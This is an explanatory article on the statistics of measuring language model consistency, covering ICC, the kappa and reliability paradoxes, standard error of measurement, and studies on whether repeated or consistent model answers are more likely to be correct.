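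| Children | Correlation between tests | Within-child standard deviation (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| First result below 1.5 litres | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| First result 1.5 litres or more | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Both halves have a lower correlation than the whole, although the test was about equally precise throughout. Bland and Altman (1986) found the same pattern when they compared two kinds of meter. They called it absurd to conclude that agreement was worse in each half of the sample than in the whole sample.

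*Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which someone measures a single person many times in pairs. The correlation between the first and second readings can then be zero, because the true value never changes. The lukewarm reviews come close to this case. The paper also describes the opposite problem in a study of ultrasound estimates of birthweight, which included many more small babies than usual. The weights had a standard deviation of 1,050 g, compared with 560 g in an unselected British sample, and this wider spread alone would raise the correlation.

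Later authors gave the two properties separate names. *When to use agreement versus reliability measures* (2006) uses "agreement" for how close repeated measurements are and reserves "reliability" for how well they distinguish people from one another. *What we talk about when we talk about reliability* makes a similar distinction between "absolute" and "relative" reliability. It suggests that the ICC may be popular because of its convenient labels, such as "poor", "good" and "excellent". Those labels don't account for how varied the sample was.

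### Right-or-wrong answers

The gap between agreement and correlation can be even larger when each answer is marked right or wrong. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each question right. Two runs give the same mark with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98. Every question is equally hard for this model, so the between-question variance is zero and the ICC is 0.

For comparison, the earlier model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% on the rest.

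| Model | Accuracy | Agreement between two runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every question | 99% | 0.98 | 0 |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Anyone who chose the model with the higher ICC would get the less accurate and less repeatable one. On a test of 100 questions, the better model has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a run, so its correlation would be undefined for about 60% of pairs of runs.

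Mustahsan and colleagues advise using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy, on the grounds that a higher ICC means more predictable behaviour. The two models above are far from tied, so they don't test that advice directly. A formula does. If a model's overall accuracy is *p*, the total variance of its marks is *p*(1 − *p*), and the noise makes up a share of 1 − ICC. Two runs give different marks with a probability of twice the noise variance, so

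$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2\,(1-\text{ICC})\,p\,(1-p)$$

If two models have the same accuracy, the one with the higher ICC also has the higher agreement, so the advice works. It also works fairly well for small gaps in accuracy near 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) hardly changes, but it can fail near 0 or 100%.

A model with a higher ICC can be less repeatable. For example, a model with 97% accuracy and an ICC of 0.40 has 96.5% agreement between runs, while a model with 95% accuracy and an ICC of 0.55 has 95.7%. Taking a higher ICC to mean better repeatability is an especially easy mistake on older benchmarks, where many current models score close to 100%. Agreement between runs is a safer tiebreaker because it measures repeatability directly.

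The same reversal appears in Mustahsan and colleagues' results for the hardest GAIA questions. GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.304 and GPT-5 had 0.629, but the published variances imply that two attempts at the same question would get the same mark 91% of the time for GPT-4o and 81% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more repeatable mainly because it was nearly always wrong (6.6% accuracy).

### The kappa paradox

Kappa can be close to zero even when two runs agree on nearly every question, as in the earlier example with 94% agreement. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It has the same cause as the low ICC for the lukewarm reviews.

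Suppose a model has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives the other answer in 5% of runs. Two runs then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of questions, whatever the usual answers are, but kappa depends on how many of those answers are "yes".

| Questions whose usual answer is "yes" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

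On Landis and Koch's scale, the same model would drop from "almost perfect" to "slight" agreement. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) side with doctors who distrust the coefficient.

But a low kappa is still a reason for concern if the rare "yes" cases matter most. In the bottom row of the table, a second run gives the same answer as the first only 19% of the time when the first answer is "yes", compared with 95% when it is "no". Reporting both percentages is clearer than reporting kappa or overall agreement alone.

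### The reliability paradox

Psychologists have had a similar problem with laboratory tasks. In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it, and they respond more slowly when those arrows point the other way. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students this task and several others in two sessions three weeks apart. The results below come from 47 students in their first study. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the noise in one person's score.

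| Measure | Standard error of measurement | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, arrows pointing the same way | 24 ms | 0.74 |
| Response time, arrows pointing opposite ways | 32 ms | 0.66 |
| Difference between the two | 15 ms | 0.40 |

The difference has the least noise but the lowest ICC. Some people are faster than others at everything, and subtracting one response time from the other removes most of that variation between people. If the shift between sessions is ignored, the figures imply that students' true response times with matching arrows had a standard deviation of about 40 ms, while the true slowdown had a standard deviation of only about 12 ms.

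This is a paradox because these effects are among the most dependable in psychology. Hedge and colleagues mention a project in which every attempt succeeded in replicating the Stroop effect, where people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. An effect replicates easily when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but that similarity leaves little of the variation between people that the ICC depends on.

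Differences between prompts can produce the same result in language models. Indeed asked models mathematics questions with and without an instruction to think step by step and calculated the ICC of the difference in correctness.

| Model | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, direct answer | ICC of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 31.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90.5% | 91.5% | 0.02 |

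Qwen usually got a question right with either prompt, so the difference was nearly always zero, and noise caused most of the few exceptions. This led to an ICC of 0.02, which doesn't mean that Qwen answered erratically. The paper itself cautions that the ICC is "not directly a measure of consistency".

### Why divide by the spread at all?

Reporting only the noise, instead of the ratio, would give a good score to a model whose answers don't depend on the question. A model that rates every review 3 has an exact agreement of 100% and a within-question standard deviation of zero, even though its ratings are useless. The correlation is undefined in this case, which at least alerts the researcher to the problem.

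Noise is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. A shop that only wants to separate good reviews from bad ones can decide for itself whether noise of 0.41 points is acceptable. This is harder with an unfamiliar scale, such as a new score for how "persuasive" a text is. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* describes the same difficulty with new psychological questionnaires. It proposes comparing the noise with the variation in the population, because the purpose of measuring is to tell people apart.

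Large errors can be tolerable if the true differences are even larger. Bland's lecture notes give the example of cotinine, a substance in saliva that shows exposure to tobacco smoke. In a group of schoolchildren, the typical error was 67% of the measured value. Bland still considers the test precise enough to distinguish many levels of exposure, because people range from very lightly exposed children to heavy smokers.

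The ratio also matters for comparing groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out in reply to papers that had claimed otherwise. Noise widens the spread within each group, so the standardised difference between groups shrinks. The observed difference equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the ICC. With an ICC of 0.40, a true difference of 0.80 standard deviations appears as about 0.51. A researcher who uses a single run to compare essays from two schools would therefore need more essays to detect the difference.

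The correlation is most informative when the questions are a representative sample of those the model will face in use. It is also useful for comparing several measures on the same subjects. Bland suggests using it to choose among questionnaire scales that the same people have filled in twice, because the scale with the highest correlation tells those people apart best.

### An experiment with reworded critiques

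Caspar Oesterheld used a score of this kind to study whether consistent models are also better at philosophy. Philosophical questions rarely have agreed answers, so it is hard to train or test models on them. People can much more easily agree that two versions of the same question deserve the same answer. If consistency correlated with skill, it could be used in place of an answer key.

The experiment used the LMCA dataset, in which models rate critiques on conceptual topics. Oesterheld had models reword critiques slightly, checked the results by hand, and ended up with 398 rewordings. Each model then rated each version 20 to 40 times on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore measured consistency across wordings and used repeated runs to average out the noise.

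For each pair of versions, Oesterheld estimated the squared difference between the model's two expected ratings. With *n* ratings of each version, averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, the estimate is

$$(\bar x-\bar y)^2-\frac{s_x^2+s_y^2}{n}$$

The subtraction is necessary because two averages will differ by chance even if the expected ratings are equal. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each average covers 20 ratings, chance alone produces an average squared difference of 0.001, which the formula subtracts. Individual estimates can therefore be negative, as the ICC can.

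Oesterheld then combined the estimates and divided the result by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. Without the division, a model could appear consistent by giving everything about the same rating. This was a risk because some of the randomly generated prompts contained only examples with very low ratings, which could lead the model to rate every critique low.

The table shows how strongly this measure of inconsistency correlated with how often a model ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order. A positive correlation means that less consistent judges tended to make more of these errors. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

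| What varied | Number | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 (*p* = 0.030) | 0.36 (*p* = 0.042) |
| Prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 (*p* = 0.0095) | 0.28 (*p* = 0.0024) |
| Prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 (*p* = 0.78) | 0.13 (*p* = 0.19) |

The relationship is weak. Even the correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in judging errors between models, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was one of the most consistent. The row for different models also leaves out a version of Qwen3 that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst model. Including it lowers Pearson's *r* to 0.19 but leaves Spearman's ρ almost unchanged at 0.35.

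The GPT-5 Nano result matters more for training, because developers can choose a prompt far more easily than they can build a better model. The result is reasonably strong evidence of some relationship, but the individual measurements were so noisy that nearly all their confidence intervals overlapped. The Haiku results don't confirm it, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because Haiku 3 had been retired.

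Oesterheld also warns that dividing by the variance can reward extreme answers. A model that often answers 0 or 1 increases the variance of its ratings, and extreme answers may be easier to repeat. Suppose that, in the varied reviews, the model had rated Q2 as 1 instead of 2 in every run, and Q6 as 5 instead of 4. The runs would disagree on the same questions and by the same amounts as before, but the ICC would rise from 0.90 to 0.93. Training a model to increase such a score could therefore teach it to exaggerate.

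### What to report alongside the correlation

The most useful companion figure for ratings is the standard error of measurement. For a single rating in the one-way model, it equals the within-question standard deviation, which is 0.41 points for both sets of reviews. (The abbreviation SEM can also stand for the standard error of the mean, a different quantity that shrinks as the number of questions grows.)

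If a paper gives only the ICC and the standard deviation of all the ratings, readers can still estimate the noise. *Reliability of the performance-based measure of executive functions in people with schizophrenia* gives the formulas:

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD}\times\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}} \qquad \text{MDC} = 1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times\text{SEM}$$

The 24 ratings of the varied reviews have a standard deviation of 1.24, so the estimate is 1.24 × √0.10 = 0.39, close to the directly calculated 0.41. The minimal detectable change (MDC) is the difference between two measurements that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Here the MDC is 1.96 × 1.41 × 0.41 = 1.13 points, so a one-point difference between two single ratings could easily be noise, but a two-point difference probably isn't. This holds for the lukewarm reviews too, despite their ICC of −0.17. The factor of 1.96 assumes a bell curve,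 so the MDC is only a guide for whole-number ratings.

Researchers sometimes leave out the ICC. *The reliability of knee joint position testing using electrogoniometry* did so because its authors expected the measurements to vary very little. They instead reported the standard error of measurement, which ranged from 0.5° to 3.3° when different testers took the measurements. Leaving out the ICC also makes sense when a model gives nearly every text the same rating, as long as researchers tell readers that the ratings barely varied.

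The within-question standard deviation is less sensitive to the choice of questions than the ICC is, but the choice still affects it. Ratings near the end of the scale have little room to vary, so a test set full of very positive reviews will make the model look more precise. Bland describes a similar problem with laboratory tests that can't detect very small amounts. If both readings are "not detectable", their difference counts as zero, whatever the true error.

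A single average standard deviation can also hide large differences between questions. In Bland's lecture notes, 20 peak flow readings from one student had a standard deviation of 14.3 litres per minute, and 20 from another had 5.7. The combined figure of 10.9 is too low for the first student and too high for the second. Listing the standard deviation separately for low, middle and high ratings would show some of these differences.

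Nominal answers have no standard deviation, so the report should give exact agreement instead. For every type of answer, it should also include the number of times the model gave each one. The varied reviews received every rating from 1 to 5, while the lukewarm ones received twenty 3s and four 4s. These counts show why the ICC is low. Readers can also use them to calculate the agreement expected by chance, which for the lukewarm reviews is (20² + 4²)/24² = 72%. The observed agreement of 67% is slightly lower, so Fleiss' kappa is negative.

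## Are consistent answers more likely to be correct?

A precise rating can still be wrong, like the reading of a bathroom scale that always shows 2 kg too much. An answer can contain random error, which changes from run to run, and systematic error, which stays the same. If $t_i$ is the correct answer to question *i*, the answer in run *j* is

$$x_{ij} = t_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $b_i$ is the systematic error and $e_{ij}$ is the noise. Repeated runs show how large the noise is, but they all share $b_i$, so a consistency score can't detect it. The simulated models that favoured long texts, for example, had high reliability despite that bias.

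Suppose the customers who wrote the eight reviews also gave star ratings. The table shows two invented versions of the customers' ratings, below the model's most common rating for each review across runs A, B and C.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's most common rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Stars, version 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
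| Stars, version 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Comparing all 24 of the model's ratings with the stars gives:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of the model's ratings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean correlation between a run and the stars | 0.94 | 0 |
| Average error (rating minus stars) | +1.04 | +0.17 |
| Ratings that match the stars exactly | 2 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

With version 1, the model ranks the reviews well but rates them about a point too high. With version 2, its average rating is about right but its ranking is useless. The ICC is the same for both versions because its formula doesn't use the stars.

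### Reliability sets a ceiling

Classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in test scores, links reliability to the correlation with a reference. The noise in a run has nothing to do with the reference, so only the model's expected answers contribute to the covariance between the two. The noise still widens the spread of the ratings, which lowers the correlation:

$$r_{\text{run, reference}} = r_{\text{expected answers, reference}} \times \sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

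A noisy reference, such as one person's opinion, lowers it further, by the square root of the reference's own reliability.

With an ICC of 0.90, the correlation between single runs and any reference can't exceed about √0.90 = 0.95 on average. Version 1 of the stars comes close to this limit. An ICC of 0.25 would lower the limit to 0.50, so a low ICC rules out a strong correlation. Even with a high ICC, the correlation can be weak or negative, because the expected answers can have any correlation with the reference.

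Exact agreement also sets an upper limit on accuracy. When two runs give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if two runs agree on a share *a* of the questions, their average accuracy is at most (1 + *a*)/2. The runs of the eight reviews agree 67% of the time, so at most 83% of the ratings can be right. Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because two runs can give the same wrong answer to every question.

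### The consistency hypothesis

There is still a good reason to expect consistent answers to be correct more often. A model that knows an answer should give it every time, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into three testable statements about repeated answers to the same question:

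- **Sim-Correct:** correct answers are more similar to other correct answers than incorrect answers are to correct ones.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to one another than incorrect answers are to one another.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers than an incorrect one is.

Only Sim-Any is useful in practice, because the other two require knowing which answers are correct.

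The team collected 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They measured the similarity of two answers mainly by the share of words the two had in common. They used a one-sided t-test to check whether the average similarity was higher for correct answers, as each statement predicts. Of the eight data sets, three covered question answering, two covered summarising news articles and three covered writing database queries.

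The differences were in the predicted direction for all three statements on all eight data sets, and were largest for Sim-Correct. The pattern was less clear for individual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia-style questions, the team had to pool about five questions before 60% of the groups passed the test for Sim-Any.

Xiao and colleagues also used an answer's average similarity to the other answers as a confidence score. They judged it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give 0.5, and the best versions of the score reached 0.76 to 0.85 on three data sets.

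These results support the hypothesis that consistent answers are more likely to be correct, but the t-tests probably overstate the evidence. Each answer appears in 29 pairs, so the similarities aren't independent. The 45 correlations from ten runs aren't independent either. Mixing temperatures also strengthened the effect. The models were from 2024 or earlier.

Discrete answers either match or don't, which makes it easy to see when Sim-Any fails. Suppose a model gives the correct option 60% of the time and each of two wrong options 20% of the time. A correct answer then matches another run with probability 0.6, and a wrong one with probability 0.2. But if the model gives one wrong option 80% of the time and the correct one 20%, the wrong answer is four times as likely to match another run, so Sim-Any scores it higher. Whether consistency indicates correctness therefore depends on how often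 the model's most common answer is wrong.

### Ding's test with 265,000 answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured whether consistent answers are more likely to be correct on two hard tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The data came from 53 "runners", who were students on a graduate computer science course. Each used the GPT-4.1 family to compare two models or two prompts, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Together they collected 5,300 sets of 50 answers, or 265,000 answers in total, to 394 different questions.

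For each set, Ding calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one and checked whether that answer was correct. The table gives the Spearman correlations between this share and correctness, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. GPT-4.1 mini appears more than once because different groups of students tested it.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.34) | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.64) |
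| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with nano | 0.30 (0.17 to 0.43) | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.75) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.39) | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.71) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.75) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 0.35 (0.24 to 0.46) | 0.52 (0.31 to 0.69) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) | 0.31 (0.13 to 0.45) |

All twelve correlations are positive, so consistent answers are more likely to be correct. Agreement predicts correctness better on AIME than on GPQA, probably because wrong answers are less likely to match when they can be any of a thousand numbers than when there are only three wrong options.

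GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its agreement meant the least. These are the GPQA results for sets in which at least 80% of the answers matched:

| Model | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in those sets | Majority wrong in all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 62% | 36% | 48% |
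| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the sets with high agreement (95% interval 40 to 56%), barely below its overall error rate of 52%. More samples wouldn't have helped much, because on 28% of the questions it was confidently wrong for every student who asked.

Part of the agreement between runs came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. Repeated runs with a fixed order can't reveal a preference for certain positions, because the preference is present in every run.

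The main result covers one model family from April 2025, and the data come from coursework. Students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record the exact model versions. A few GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than mini's (0.89 against 0.82) but no more accurate. However, the difference between the two models' correlations was too small to distinguish from chance.

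Ding also had three Claude models answer each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it had high agreement. Error rates at high agreement can therefore differ considerably, even between two models from the same company.

### Tests on newer models

Consistency predicts correctness better in some newer tests, but many wrong answers are still consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. It measured consistency across altered versions of each question, such as paraphrases and translations, instead of identical repeats.

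| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong that consistent answers had. But 60% of all errors were in the consistent group, because it contained 90% of the answers.

Repeating identical requests about legal documents gave similar results. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models decided whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 such questions twelve times each and never changed an answer, but five of its 30 answers were wrong. For 93 further contracts, the team used each of four request formats three times. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer in all twelve calls for 76 contracts and was right on 70 of them (92%). GPT-5.6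 Terra did so for 72 contracts and was right on 64 (89%).

Consistent answers are less often correct when weak models answer hard multiple-choice questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small, older models. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the 2025 repetition study, less accurate models also tended to be less accurate on the questions they answered consistently.

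When a model reasons before answering, it makes fewer errors, but repeating the question is less likely to expose the ones that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Averaged over ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on. But in all ten, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

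Models that approach perfect scores also seem to miss the same questions repeatedly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models from 2025 on the US law school admission test. GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right. When the strongest models missed a question, they typically got it wrong in all five samples.

### Asking a different model

A second model can catch some of these repeated errors because it may tend to make different ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated an error.

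Other tests found more overlap. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 cases in which both of their models were consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the models failed independently. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 GPQA questions, but on none of 530 mathematics problems. On one of the six, all four reported an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between runs of one model, but different models can share a convention or a misconception.

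### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Ratings can go wrong in the same way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used two small models, run on a local computer, to score 300 short texts from 0 to 100, three times each. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, had written the texts in response to 100 questions and instructions. Nine people scored the same texts.

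| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Average error (model minus people) | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of the error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Noise can't explain these low correlations, because the models' scores hardly varied between runs and the average human score had a reliability of 0.996. Even a judge with an ICC of 0.90 could have reached a correlation of about 0.95. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B but was further from the human scores.

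The judges gave scores that were too high and also ranked answers poorly. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA-3-8B score would remove its average error but leave its correlation with people's scores at 0.275. That correlation also varied by subject. It was 0.59 for factual questions but 0.03 for mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.51.

The two judge models correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either did with people, so their agreement would have been a misleading check of their accuracy. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because Tiwari resampled texts individually, even though each question had produced three. The results are also specific to two old, small judge models and one very weak model that wrote the texts, and stronger judges may do much better.

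### When to check against a reference

Consistency is most useful for deciding where to look for errors. In the financial data, a reviewer who checked only the 10% of answers with consistency below 0.8 would have found 40% of the errors. Consistency can also save money. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers clearly agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

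Agreement between runs is the strongest evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible answers and the model is usually correct on similar questions. It is weak evidence on hard questions with few options. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options between runs makes agreement more informative, because a model that tends to pick the option in a certain position will then give different answers.

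Certifying answers by their consistency requires a reference standard, such as an answer key or expert labels. The check must include consistent answers, because checking only those that vary between runs would miss every error the model repeats each time. If experts check 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate among such answers could still be about 3%. The result applies only to that model, prompt and type of question.

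Some questions, such as how positive a review sounds, have no answer key. For these, the best reference is usually the average rating of several people. Researchers should measure how well those people agree before attributing a low correlation to the model.
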